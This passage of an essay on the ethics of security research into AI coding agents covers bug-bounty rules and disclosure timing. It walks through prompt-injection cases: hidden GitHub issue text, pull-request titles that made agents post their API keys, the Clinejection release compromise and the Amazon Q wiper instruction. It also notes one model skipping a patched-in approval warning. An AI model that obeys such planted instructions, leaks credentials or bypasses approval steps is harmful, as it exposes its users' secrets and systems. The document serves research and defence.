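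OpenAI also requires anyone testing the connectors between agents and outside tools to comply with third parties' terms of service. Under a similar rule for all tests, Meged would have had to check Hugging Face's terms before using its counters.

Vendors' demands for proof can push researchers further than such rules allow. When Meged reported that Claude Code could read files it should not reach, Anthropic replied, according to the notes on his talk, that this fell outside its threat model but that getting data out would be of interest, so he got data out. OpenAI's rules would have required him to stop as soon as confidential data appeared. That seems right, because one secret is enough to prove the point and each additional one gives the vendor more to replace. The requirement that an injection work half the time creates a similar pressure. A researcher can repeat an injection twenty times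 on a private account without bothering anyone, but on a public repository each attempt is another false bug report that a maintainer may have to read.

Vendors sometimes permit research without paying for it. OpenAI's security programme extended its safe harbour to research on model behaviour that followed the policy, but usually paid nothing for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* covers researchers who reported that an attacker could get the two companies' security tools to run malicious code. The researchers noted that their work fell outside the companies' disclosure policies. Some programmes are open only to selected people. OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms, which researchers apply to join, and GitHub now has a private bounty scheme beside its public one, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures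 bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

### Whether paying for each finding hides the real fault

Meged thinks Anthropic was right to pay him and does not accuse it of bad faith. He complained to Help Net Security that a bounty puts a price on one bug, so a vendor can pay the same researcher repeatedly for breaking the same part of a system and treat the matter as closed each time. He argues that the fault in all three products was structural. One part of the software around the model labels a command or file as safe, and a later, more powerful part relies on that label without checking whether it still holds. Google announced its repair as an "Update to the Trust Model", which he thinks at least identifies the problem.

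OpenAI's terms give this argument some support. Its safety bounty covers only weaknesses that the company can address through a clear set of steps, and OpenAI told researchers that it could not reward requests for "general product improvements". Under such terms, a researcher might earn nothing for reporting that the whole design is unsound, even if breaking it in three places could earn three bounties.

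Still, Meged himself says each of Anthropic's patches fixed the flaw it targeted, and a company can change a filter much faster than an architecture. His employer also stands to gain if customers conclude that patching is not enough. The better evidence for his view is that he found the same kind of fault in products that three companies had built separately. Paying researchers for each finding gives them a reason to attack the same system again after every patch. Anthropic might have learned as much with fewer attacks if it had invited Meged to review the design after his first report.

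### The vendor's agent and the customer's agent

A vendor can permit tests of the agents it runs, but not of the agents its customers run, even when the software is identical. Suppose the volunteers who maintain Ines's booking software install Claude Code Action to sort their issues. The agent has their token and access to their secrets, and the volunteers will have to clean up if Tom's injection goes wrong. Tom can infer from Anthropic's bounty that the company wants reports of faults in its product, but not that the volunteers want him to look for those faults in their repository.

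Many projects are in the volunteers' position. SC Media reports that Novee noted similar configurations outside the vendors' own repositories. In *PromptPwnd*, an article for the security company Aikido, Daelman claims that a related pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies. Researchers can look for these configurations without sending the companies anything, because anyone can read the workflow files in public repositories, and Aikido has published rules for scanning them. If Tom finds a risky configuration, he can reproduce it in his own repository and write to the project's owner.

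Customers can give permission themselves, as the data company Snowflake did by running its own bounty through HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes. In June 2026 an automated tool from Wiz found that anyone could run commands in one of Snowflake's workflows by opening an issue with a crafted title. This was an ordinary programming fault rather than an injection into an agent, but a customer-run bounty would suit agents equally well. According to ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*, Snowflake received the report through its own programme, fixed the fault quickly and found no sign that anyone else had exploited it.

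A probe on a vendor's own repository can affect other people, because other agents also read the issue tracker. If a researcher addresses an instruction to any agent that reads it, a customer's coding assistant may obey it as readily as the vendor's agent does. The vendor can't consent to that for its customers, so its permission is useful only if the researcher can limit the test to the vendor's agent.

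### Tests by arrangement

Vendors can avoid most of these difficulties by arranging the attack themselves. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tests of proprietary products, which a team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. One product was an assistant that read GitHub issues and proposed fixes. The team received its code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and attacked a copy in an isolated environment to avoid disrupting the live service.

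The results were no better than Meged's. An outsider could use an issue to corrupt the assistant's fixes and run commands on its host machine. From there the team could also reach storage containing copies of other repositories, so even an arranged test needs rules about what the testers may open. The other product, a platform for building agents, kept files between sessions, which risked letting one user read another's data. Eykholt and colleagues promptly reported the findings to the people responsible.

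The assistant's developers had assumed that a user who tags an issue for the agent is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues reject this because an issue can contain instructions that the user can't see. The same objection applies to the argument that Ines, by switching on an agent, has agreed to whatever strangers tell it to do.

Arranged tests have a disadvantage for the public. Eykholt and colleagues describe the products only by function, so customers cannot tell whether they use one. Meged named his three vendors, so anyone running their software could check their own configuration. For this reason, independent testing is worth protecting, even though a commissioned tester has much clearer permission.

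### Forty-three attacks on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo made the first large count of hidden instructions to agents on GitHub, searching 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. These included every public issue and pull request that users created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest came from an incomplete archive going back to August 2025.

In a trial, searching for phrases typical of injections produced 123 candidates, but 116 were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing injections. The researchers therefore looked for hidden text instead. GitHub users can put comments in a post's source that the site doesn't display, but an agent that receives the raw text reads them. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. The researchers used language models to narrow these to 13,141, removed 7,890 whose hidden text came from projects' own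 templates, and reviewed the other 5,251 by hand.

The researchers found 2,281 hidden texts aimed at AI, but only 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched. Most of the others were projects' notes to their own agents, and some were rules or traps for contributors' agents. The count of 43 is a minimum because it excludes visible injections.

Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. More than half of the 43 addressed a specific agent run by the targeted project, and nine named the agent's real tools or output fields. Nakibly and Babo take this as evidence that the attackers had studied their targets. They are probably right, but a careful researcher would also study the target to avoid affecting anyone else's agent.

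Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks offline to five models with imitation tools. Four models never obeyed, and the smallest carried out 8 of the attacks. The results are only a rough guide to how live agents would respond, because the researchers recorded one response from each model to each attack and had to approximate the projects' own set-ups. But they got this evidence without sending anything to a live agent.

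### Telling a probe from an attack

Six of the 43 attacks sent data to request-capture services, which are websites that record whatever a program sends them. Researchers favour these services because an entry in the record proves that a payload ran. Some of the senders may well have been researchers, since several of the attacks were on projects with public bug bounties, and the accounts behind them that Nakibly and Babo could check had a median age of 2.8 years. Nakibly and Babo classed all six as attacks anyway, reasoning that a capture service can receive real secrets and that a successful probe looks the same as an attack to the victim.

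They excluded 11 declared security tests. To be excluded, a test had to be harmless and show that it was a test, for example by sending the agent to an address that cannot receive data or asking it to print a test marker. They did not exclude texts that claimed to be tests but also told the agent to run commands, because "an unverifiable claim of testing costs an attacker nothing".

This rule is sensible for a census. The reviewers could see the text, the repository and the author's history, but not the vendor's inbox. The maintainers also have much the same work to do on the first day whoever sent the text, because a stranger has their token and they have to replace it and find out what happened in the meantime. Criminals could easily exploit a rule that relied on apparent good intentions.

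The classification is less convincing as a judgement about blame, though. Nakibly and Babo define an attack as text that tries to make someone else's agent act against that party's interests. A vendor that invites tests within certain limits has decided they are in its interests. If a researcher stays within those limits, takes as little as possible and reports it the same day, the probe does not fit the definition well, even if a thief could have written the same text. A test like Meged's, hidden in an issue, would have been counted in the census as an attempt to steal secrets. Intent matters because a thief will use the token that a researcher will delete. The vendor cannot observe intent, but it can check whether the sender stayed within the limits and how soon the report arrived.

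Researchers who leave a working injection online after a test have little claim to this more generous treatment. One of the six probes, on OpenAI's Codex repository in April 2026, was disguised as an update to the labelling agent's instructions. It instructed the agent to contact a capture service, list a few of its environment settings and name the account it was running under. This information would be of limited use to a thief, and the sender may have been hoping for a bounty. But the settings could have included a secret, the capture service belonged to someone else, and the hidden text was still in place when Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November. That day, 34 of the 43 attacks were still intact, including some in closed issues, because closing an issue does not remove its text.

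Senders can make a probe easier to recognise as research, most usefully by choosing an effect that would be worthless to a thief. Tom could ask the vendor's agent to include a nonsense word in its ordinary public reply, which would prove that the agent had obeyed him without sending data anywhere. He could also address the agent by name and remove the instruction as soon as he had his answer. Advance notice is harder to fake than a signature. If Tom tells the vendor beforehand which word he will use, the vendor can match it to the agent's reply in minutes. Vendors could help by placing a worthless credential within the agent's reach and paying anyone who reports it, so that nobody needs to take a real one.

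However, a nonsense word, like a visit to Zenity's link, does not show that the agent would reveal a secret. A vendor that expects a test may also spoil the result by watching for it. Researchers who need stronger evidence can test a private copy with dummy secrets, or ask the vendor in writing how far they may go.

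## Reporting a weakness in an agent: whom to tell, when to publish, what to withhold

After a successful test, a researcher knows how to make someone's agent misbehave, and most of the people at risk do not. Security researchers have an established routine for this, called coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell those who can fix the weakness and then publish after an agreed or announced delay. The routine developed around ordinary software faults, which a vendor can usually fix permanently. It suits agents less well, and it failed in different ways in two cases from early 2026.

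### The routine for ordinary software

Suppose Tom finds an ordinary programming fault in the booking software that Ines's shop uses. The fault lets anyone who edits a web address in a certain way read other people's bookings. He reports it privately to the volunteers who maintain the software and explains how to reproduce it. They confirm the fault and estimate how long a repair will take. Tom and the volunteers then agree to keep the fault secret during an embargo, which often lasts 90 days from the report.

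When the repair is ready, the volunteers release a new version with a public advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions and the steps users should take. They usually also get a CVE number, which identifies the weakness in an international catalogue. Ines does not read security news, but the company that hosts her website may run a scanner that checks installed software against the catalogue and would flag her old version. Tom publishes his technical account at about the same time, so that other developers can avoid the mistake and other researchers can check the repair.

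The delay is fair to Ines because a repair is on its way and she could do little without it. The deadline helps her too, because volunteers without one might never get round to the work. If they do not answer, Tom publishes on the date he announced, or sooner if criminals have already found the fault. When one fault affects many products, he can ask for help from a coordinator such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts the vendors and tries to get them to agree on a single publication date.

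### Where agents strain the routine

There may never be a version of an agent that is safe from injection. Mecca and colleagues' hidden payloads worked in 13 of 30 combinations of skill and model. They then had their system write patches for the five skills and ran the attacks again, which still worked in three of the 30. One patch required the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's agreement, but one model skipped the warning and carried on. A vendor that ships a patch like this makes its customers safer but can't tell them when the attack will stop working, which is when an embargo is supposed to end.

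Many vendors do not ship a patch. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a long series of weaknesses in agents. Willison noted in *The Summer of Johann* that vendors had fixed some of them, but that in "an alarming number of cases" they had not done so within 90 or 120 days. Rehberger then published anyway, as the routine allows. Readers could avoid the unfixed weaknesses only by using the agents differently or giving them up.

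It is also less clear who should receive the report. If Ines's agent obeys a forum comment, the model's maker could train the model to resist such text, the company that built the agent could make it ask before sending email, and Ines could remove its access to email. Each can argue, with some justification, that one of the others should have prevented the result. The same comment may also work on agents from a dozen other companies.

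Publishing the details is also riskier. A criminal who reads a description of the booking fault still has to write code to exploit it, but can paste the text of an injection as it is. A summary is not much safer, because anyone who knows what kind of message works on agents can write one. The risk may fade sooner than with ordinary software, though, since an injection that works today may fail on the next model.

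### "Comment and Control": three payments and no advisory

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack he had developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against three products that run inside GitHub's automation: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and Copilot Agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

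*Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes how Guan put an instruction in the title of a pull request and Anthropic's tool posted its own API key as a public comment. Google's agent also published its key, in an issue that anyone could read. GitHub's agent had three further layers of protection, which filtered its environment, scanned for secrets and restricted its network access. Guan got past all three, by his own account, which ThreatCluster reposted. An attacker needed no server to collect the secrets, because the agents posted them on GitHub.

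All three vendors paid. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, Anthropic paid $100, GitHub paid $500, and Google's payment was undisclosed, but Guan reports that Google paid $1,337. These sums are small for stolen credentials. The more serious complaint is that none of the vendors published an advisory or obtained a CVE number, so people running older versions had no way of knowing they were at risk.

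Their silence hurt careful users most. Many projects tie their workflows to one fixed version of a tool, which is good practice because it keeps a tampered update from reaching them automatically. It also keeps fixes from reaching them automatically, so someone has to tell the project to move to a newer version. Without an advisory or a CVE number, the project's scanner can't flag the old one.

*Three AI coding agents* reports that Anthropic said it had built the tool for trusted input and that users who opened it to outsiders accepted the extra risk. Anthropic updated its documentation to explain this. Google did not respond. Anthropic has a reasonable point, because some of these weaknesses depend on how a customer sets up the tool, and an advisory that lists defective versions does not describe a risky setting very well. But new documentation mainly helps people who are about to install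 the tool. Existing users, whose keys were at risk, had little reason to read the instructions again.

Vendors have also given CVE numbers to similar weaknesses. Willison lists one from 2025 for GitHub Copilot, where an injection led the agent to edit a configuration file and then run an attacker's code. *Exploit Brief*, a July 2026 report from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the industry, cites two from 2026 for faults in Claude Code's sandbox. The CVE catalogue can therefore include weaknesses in agents, at least when someone can identify a faulty component.

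Guan's post was the only warning that many users could have had, which is a good reason for him to have written it. However, scanning tools do not pick up blog posts, and a volunteer who set up the agent a year ago may never see it. A vendor that asks a researcher for confidentiality is asking to keep users uninformed for their own good. Once the confidential period ends, the vendor has a duty to warn them, even if it has paid the researcher.

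### "Clinejection": five weeks of silence

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Code Action, to sort incoming issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands. Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explained how an attacker could use an issue title to take control of it. The attacker could then plant files in a store that Cline's nightly release process also used, and steal the credentials for publishing new versions when that process ran. Millions of developers would then have received whatever the attacker published, many of them automatically.

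Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository using his own API key, so he never made Cline's agent do anything. His attempts to report the weakness went as follows.

- **1 January 2026:** He filed a private report through GitHub and emailed Cline's security address.
- **8 January:** He emailed one of Cline's developers, after another researcher had tried to get the team's attention on the chat service Discord.
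- **18 January:** He sent a direct message to Cline's chief executive on X.
- **7 February:** He wrote to the company again and received a ticket number.
- **9 February:** He published.

The report had gone unread for 39 days. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of the post, according to Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. The company thanked Khan the next day and later told him that its response time had been "unacceptable".

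On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that he held working credentials for publishing Cline, and Khan passed the message on. Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced all its publication credentials and found no unauthorised releases, and that users did not need to do anything. But it had deleted the wrong token. On 17 February somebody used the one it should have deleted to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, the assistant that many Moltbook agents run on. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that this version was available for about eight hours.

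The damage seems to have been small. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, objects to Cline's own "low severity" label. Both assessments are defensible, since little happened to the users who installed the bad version, but an attacker who could add OpenClaw could also have added a program that stole their passwords.

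### Whether Khan's post helped the attacker

The break-in probably came before Khan's post, although the malicious release eight days after the post makes him easy to blame. Khan had been checking Cline's public build records since he reported the weakness, and he found suspicious failures in the nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. The failures showed signs of Cacheract, a tool he had written and published to demonstrate attacks on GitHub's shared storage.

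The independent investigation concluded that the attacker had found and used Khan's proof of concept before Khan meant to publish it. Grith says the attacker found it in Khan's test copy of Cline's repository, but SafeDep points out that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the token. If the investigators are right, Khan's private reports protected Cline's users less than he thought. A researcher who attacks a copy of somebody's project should keep the copy private, because a public copy discloses the attack as soon as it is posted.

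Khan had released Cacheract as a demonstration, and since December 2025 it had automated the step from controlling a minor workflow to controlling the release process. Defenders can use such a tool to test their own projects, and its recognisable traces helped Khan notice the intrusion. It may also have saved the intruder much work. Both effects are hard to measure, but a researcher who publishes a working tool is partly responsible for how quickly others can exploit the next weakness.

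The post itself looks much better. It led Cline to remove the agent and replace its other publication credentials, including those for the editor extension, which most of its users have. It also told users to switch off automatic updates, which would have protected anyone who kept them off until the malicious release was withdrawn. Without the post, an attacker who already held the credentials could have released malicious code through any of three distribution channels. By 17 February he could use only the command-line tool. He may have acted sooner because he knew he had little time, but Cline would have been no safer if he had waited.

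Khan's choices were still open to criticism. He published after 39 days, well short of the usual 90, and his timeline does not record that he told Cline when he would publish. The signs of an intrusion justify the short wait, since secrecy no longer protected anyone if criminals already had the method. They were also a reason to try harder to find someone else who could act, but his timeline lists only attempts to reach Cline. GitHub, Anthropic, the services that distribute Cline's software or a coordinator might have reached the company, or warned its users, a week earlier.

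Khan could also have left out the details. His post included an example of the issue title and the steps that followed, while the vulnerable agent was still running. Users only needed to know to stop updating. However, Cline's workflow file was public and Aikido had already described the faulty pattern, so a competent attacker who read a vague warning could have worked out the rest in an afternoon. Cline had also ignored a detailed private report, though a vague post might have embarrassed the company into reading it. If that had failed, Khan could have published the details a day later.

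### Whom researchers told in 2026

Khan knew which company had to act, but researchers who study agents in general often find that the same attack works on many products. They have reached different conclusions about whom to tell.

Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Voluntary Servitude* that fake customer reviews could steer an agent's recommendations without containing any instruction. A review that accused a tour operator of a safety failing led the agent to rule that operator out and recommend the attacker's business instead. The reviews succeeded in 60.4 per cent of cases, nearly as often as ordinary injections, and one commercial filter let all of them through. The team notified the makers of all six models and the vendors of four browser agents and two filters. Each notice started a 90-day embargo, which the team would extend if a vendor was working on a fix.

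The notices were more useful than most because the team could include a remedy. An extra instruction telling the agent to look for independent support before ruling out a business on safety grounds cut the attack's success rate from 68.4 to 3.6 per cent. Zendel and colleagues published that instruction in full straight away. They printed one abridged review for each kind of attack and withheld the full set until after the embargo, when other researchers could request it under restricted terms.

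Even this careful arrangement has gaps. The paper explains how to construct the reviews, and a fraudster who can write a convincing complaint hardly needs the templates. He can also learn from the published remedy how to get around it. He would reword the same complaint and post it from several accounts, a tactic the team did not test. But the remedy helps immediately against fraudsters who have not adapted, and most may never do so.

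Stav Cohen, one of the researchers behind Zenity's Moltbook map, also co-wrote the academic paper, which Zenity did not fund or direct. The Moltbook account mentions no notice to anyone, while the paper describes notices to every vendor concerned. The two projects differ in many ways, but conference expectations seem to have contributed to this difference.

Syros and colleagues told fewer people about the 44 attacks that MUZZLE found. They told only the developers of the two agents and Mozilla, which developed the simulated web they used and employs two of the researchers. They did not tell OpenAI or Alibaba, whose models they used, because they considered prompt injection a known class of threat that both companies had already studied, not a fault that warrants a CVE number.

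This is sensible up to a point, since OpenAI would learn nothing new from being told that a model sometimes obeys injected text. But the team had 44 specific attacks, which a model maker could use to test or train its next model, and emailing them would have taken very little effort. The case for doing so became stronger when neither agent's developers replied, because the model makers were then the only others who could have reduced the danger. Syros and colleagues also published MUZZLE's code, which can generate new attacks, while the weaknesses they reported were still unfixed.

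Mecca and colleagues faced a similar problem on a smaller scale, with five vulnerable skills by different authors. They notified each author, offered to help with a repair, and withheld the names of the skills until the authors had a chance to respond. But their appendix reports the vulnerable lines, and the skills come from a public catalogue. Unless the team altered those lines, a patient reader could identify the skills by searching for them.

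### When the attack text is already public

Nakibly and Babo published the 43 hidden texts from their census of GitHub, all of them attacks written by other people. They removed usernames and replaced any credentials with placeholders but otherwise left the texts unchanged, and they warned readers never to feed them to an agent that can act. They argued that developers need real attacks to test their agents against, and that all of these texts were already public.

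The argument is good for developers but weaker for the projects under attack, because a text buried among millions of others is only technically public, and a short list is much easier to use. Nakibly and Babo acknowledge that naming the projects could draw attention to vulnerable workflows, but answer that researchers had already written about most of the projects' agents.

The researchers could have reduced this risk by telling the projects. Thirty of the 43 attacks came from accounts other than the repository owner's, so about thirty short messages would have covered those. The maintainers could then have deleted the text, which most of them had probably never seen. The ethics statement does not mention any such messages, and when the researchers checked in November, only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. When a text is already online, it seems obvious to tell the people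 who host it first, give them a week or two to take it down, and then publish the collection.

### The case for publishing at once

Some researchers see no point in delaying publication when they expect that a weakness will never be fixed. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, published by Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov in July 2026, describes how Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could run a malicious program when a user asked them to check somebody else's code for security problems. The attack relied on an ordinary-looking passage of documentation that recommended a checking script. The brief reproduces the passage and explains how Khlaaf and Milanov disguised the program.

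In its summary, the AI Now Institute argues that nobody can fix such flaws in the model, because they follow from its design. It advises organisations not to use agents in cyber defence or critical infrastructure. If the institute is right, the vendor can do nothing useful during an embargo, while users who learn of the problem can stop using the agent immediately.

It is unclear from the summary whether the institute notified Anthropic or OpenAI in advance. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the companies' disclosure policies did not cover the work, so the researchers could not expect a bounty or a safe harbour. That would not be a reason to withhold the findings from the companies, because a warning could still benefit their customers.

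A vendor that cannot remove the general weakness may still be able to block a particular route, so the claim that nothing can be done is also too strong. According to the brief itself, Anthropic had issued three patches within six months for attacks through configuration files. A few days' notice might have allowed both companies to make their agents ask before running an unknown program from an untrusted project. Khlaaf and Milanov could then have published the same argument about the limits of current models, and it would have been just as persuasive.

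Publication puts pressure on vendors, which is perhaps a better reason to publish. Cline is one example, and Notion, which makes a note-taking and document service, may be another. According to Breached.Company, a researcher reported on 24 December that Notion's AI features could leak data, Notion closed the report five days later as "Not Applicable", and it fixed the fault only after the researcher published on 7 January. A vendor that says a report does not describe a security problem has little reason to object when the researcher discusses it in public.

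But researchers should be able to show that they tried to report the weakness privately. After another disclosure in the same week, IBM said it could find no record that anyone had notified it directly. Outsiders cannot tell whether a message went astray or nobody sent one. Khan's dated list of messages is a good model, because it lets readers judge whether he gave Cline a fair chance.

### The case for waiting

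Delaying publication of a weakness in an agent gives vendors time to repair what they can, and it keeps the attack from people who could not have devised it themselves. In the "Comment and Control" case, the vendors received reports before Guan published. It would have been reckless to publish a method for extracting API keys from GitHub projects on the day he discovered it.

But the usual 90 days is a poor guide. When a company runs the agent on its own servers, or can switch it off as Cline did, a repair may take minutes. When thousands of projects run their own copies, 90 days may be too short for them to update, even after the vendor has released a fix. And if one weakness affects eleven companies, as it did for Zendel and colleagues, waiting for the slowest can delay a warning that customers of the other ten could already use.

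Researchers can deal with most of this by publishing in two stages. Users need to know which products are affected and which permissions to remove, and that information is of little help to an attacker. Researchers could publish it within days if the vendor does not reply, or as soon as there are signs of an attack. The technical account can follow when the vendor has repaired what it can. An early warning does show criminals where to look, so researchers would have to decide how much to say about a product whose workings are public, as Cline's were.

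### The case for keeping the text back

Researchers could also publish their findings without ever releasing the attack text. Readers can learn from Zendel and colleagues how often the fake reviews worked, on which models and against which filters, without seeing the reviews, which would be of no use to Ines but might help a criminal.

However, if the text the agents read is withheld, other researchers cannot check the success rate and developers cannot confirm that a repair works. Sharing it on request is a reasonable compromise, but someone has to handle the requests. In this case they go to one author's personal email address, so access depends on his judgement about strangers and on how long he keeps answering.

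Withholding an attack's text also protects less as language models improve, because a criminal can ask one to write many variants of any attack he has read about. Withholding probably helps most when the text is unusually effective, nobody has posted it before, and many agents are still vulnerable to it. It helps very little when the text is a crude instruction of a kind that has been on the web for years. A program that generates attacks calls for more caution than any single text, because it will keep producing new attacks after vendors have dealt with the old ones.

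Tom's case is easier than any of these. If his forum comment prompts the bicycle shop's agent to send a greeting, he should write to Ines first, because she can cut off the agent's access to its mailbox and payment card that afternoon. He should then report the weakness to the company that built the agent, which can warn its other customers, and send a copy of the report to the model's maker. When he publishes, he can describe the product and the settings that made it vulnerable, but he has no reason to name the shop.

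## Amazon Q, 2025: a destructive instruction presented as a warning

In July 2025 Amazon released a version of Amazon Q, its coding assistant, containing an outsider's instruction to wipe users' files and cloud resources. The outsider went to the press only after the text had reached users' machines, whereas Khan had spent 39 days trying to contact Cline before he published anything. The outsider called the instruction a warning and said they had deliberately made it defective. It did fail, and Amazon says no customer lost anything, so the case is a good test of how much a good motive can excuse.

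### How the text got into the release

Amazon Q has an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The extension's source code is in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose changes by submitting a pull request. In the first press report, 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the hacker claimed to have gained access simply by submitting one.

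Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025), later explained that a pull request could trigger CodeBuild, its automated software-building service, and that code in the request could then read the build machine's memory and extract the repository's access token. Amazon had given that token more permissions than it needed, so anyone who held it could change the extension.

In Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury worked out the next steps from an archive of public GitHub activity. On Sunday 13 July an account put the instruction in a backup file. Twenty minutes later the same account changed the packaging script to fetch this file and build it into the extension, but only in production builds, which kept it out of Amazon's tests. Amazon released the result as version 1.84.0 on 17 July. It removed the change the next day and released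 version 1.85.0 about 31 hours after 1.84.0.

The planted code would start when a user opened the extension, pass the instruction to Amazon Q's command-line tool, and let the tool act without the user's approval. The agents at risk therefore belonged to Amazon's customers. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) gives more than 964,000 installations of the extension, and PC Gamer's *Hacker claims to have exposed Amazon's 'AI security theater'* gives 927,289. Both figures cover all versions of the extension, and Amazon's bulletins don't state how many machines received version 1.84.0.

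It is still unclear when the person obtained the token. They told 404 Media that they submitted the pull request in late June, but Bargury found no activity in the repository that month from the account that planted the code. In a follow-up on his site, mbgsec (2025), he reported finding no deleted pull requests from June either. The person may have used another account. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* also explains that an attacker could add the hostile code to a request, wait for the build to run, and then erase it.

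### What Amazon told users

Amazon released 1.85.0 without an announcement. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, complained that the bad version had disappeared from the extension's download page with no advisory or changelog entry. 404 Media published its story on 23 July, and AWS issued a bulletin that evening, about eleven hours later. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* points out that an earlier notice would have let customers check their computers immediately. A former AWS manager told the reporter that the poor communication was arguably a bigger mistake than the malicious code.

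The bulletin became more candid over the next two days. In the first version, which SC Media quoted, AWS described an unapproved change that somebody had "attempted". In a copy in thenote.app's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS claimed that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". By 25 July, AWS admitted in its own *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that it had distributed the malicious code to customers. It said that a syntax error had stopped the code from changing anything on their systems. It asked users to remove every copy of 1.84.0, including versions adapted by other developers, because the code was still inside.

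Accounts differ on whether the code ran. According to the catalogue entry in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, it ran when a user launched the extension, but the error kept it from successfully calling the Q command-line tool. Wiz's *CodeBreach* also reports that it ran on users' machines and then failed. Most likely, the planted program started but the agent never received the instruction.

Quinn doubted that Amazon could know nobody had lost data, since the instruction told the agent to record its deletions only on the user's machine. This was a fair objection on 23 July, when Amazon had given no reason for its confidence. The syntax error is a good reason, because Amazon could find it by reading the code, without inspecting anyone's computer.

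### Whether the person meant it to fail

The person told 404 Media that the text was "a wiper designed to be defective as a warning", and that they wanted to see whether Amazon would publicly admit its poor security. They called that security "theater", meaning it looked reassuring but protected very little.

There is some evidence for this account. The person had already said that the wiper was defective when AWS first publicly mentioned a syntax error. Their claim that they could have done far more damage is credible, because someone who can add a program to the extension doesn't need an agent's help to delete files. The Stack thought the error was probably intentional. Bargury described a careful intruder who waited for a Sunday, studied the build scripts and copied the description of a harmless change. A person that careful would probably have noticed a broken payload.

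But the same care also hid the text from Amazon, which fits poorly with the claim that it was a warning. On the morning of 13 July, the account that planted the code had posted a furious complaint that called Q deceptive and urged people to boycott it. Wiz attributes the wiper's failure to a typo. By the time 404 Media published its story, the wiper had been out for six days without any known damage. Anyone whose attack had failed would have had an obvious reason to say the failure was intentional.

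The person could have proved that the error was deliberate by sending Amazon or a journalist a dated description of it before the release. Without one, the claim is plausible but nobody can verify it.

### The case for a public scare

If the claim is true, the best defence of the person's conduct is that a company can ignore a private report with almost no consequences, while its customers remain exposed to anyone else who finds the same weakness. On this argument, only public embarrassment makes the company act, and a frightening demonstration that cannot hurt anyone is an easy way to cause it.

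Vendors do ignore reports, as Cline did. Amazon's statement to the press also supports this argument, because a spokesperson called the incident an attempt to exploit "a known issue". Quinn took this to mean that Amazon had known about the problem and not fixed it in time. Amazon told its customers nothing for several days after removing the code, and spoke only when 404 Media reported the incident. If the person wanted to find out whether Amazon would disclose the incident unprompted, it did not.

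In December, Fortune (2025) called the Amazon Q incident "perhaps the most eye-opening" security incident of the year involving AI coding tools. The incident also prompted Wiz to examine how Amazon used CodeBuild, and Wiz found a more dangerous weakness.

However, the evidence that Amazon ignored private reports is weak. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported the CodeBuild weakness privately, and AWS says it discovered the intrusion while investigating. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) quotes a version of the bulletin that gives the same order of events. AWS did not date the researchers' report, so the speed of its response is unclear. But it removed the planted code five days before 404 Media's story, so the publicity can't have prompted the removal, and Amazon probably knew about the code for most of the time it kept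 quiet.

Wiz also reported its later finding privately, telling AWS on 25 August 2025 that outsiders could take over the repository for a software library used in the AWS Console, the website where customers manage their cloud accounts. AWS met the researchers the same day and fixed the main fault within 48 hours. AWS (2026) reports that it also checked its other open-source repositories and found no sign that anyone else had used the weakness. Amazon may have moved so fast because the July incident had embarrassed it, and a defender of the person behind that incident could fairly give them some credit for the speed. But the protection AWS added after July missed one of the processes holding a token, and AWS closed that gap only after Wiz's report.

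Private disclosure also had a drawback, because Wiz published nothing until 15 January 2026 and other CodeBuild customers who had made the same mistake in their settings waited almost five months for a public explanation. A scare would have reached them sooner, but so would an ordinary article. In October 2025 AWS issued a bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), in response to posts from Rehberger's August series about injections that worked against Q. Rehberger had put public pressure on Amazon without putting anything into a product that its customers would install.

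### What the wiper added

The person who inserted the instruction proved that an outsider could get text into an official release of Amazon Q. The instruction never reached the agent, so the incident did not show whether Q would obey a command to wipe a machine. A harmless sentence in the same place would have proved as much, and the destructive wording only made the demonstration more frightening.

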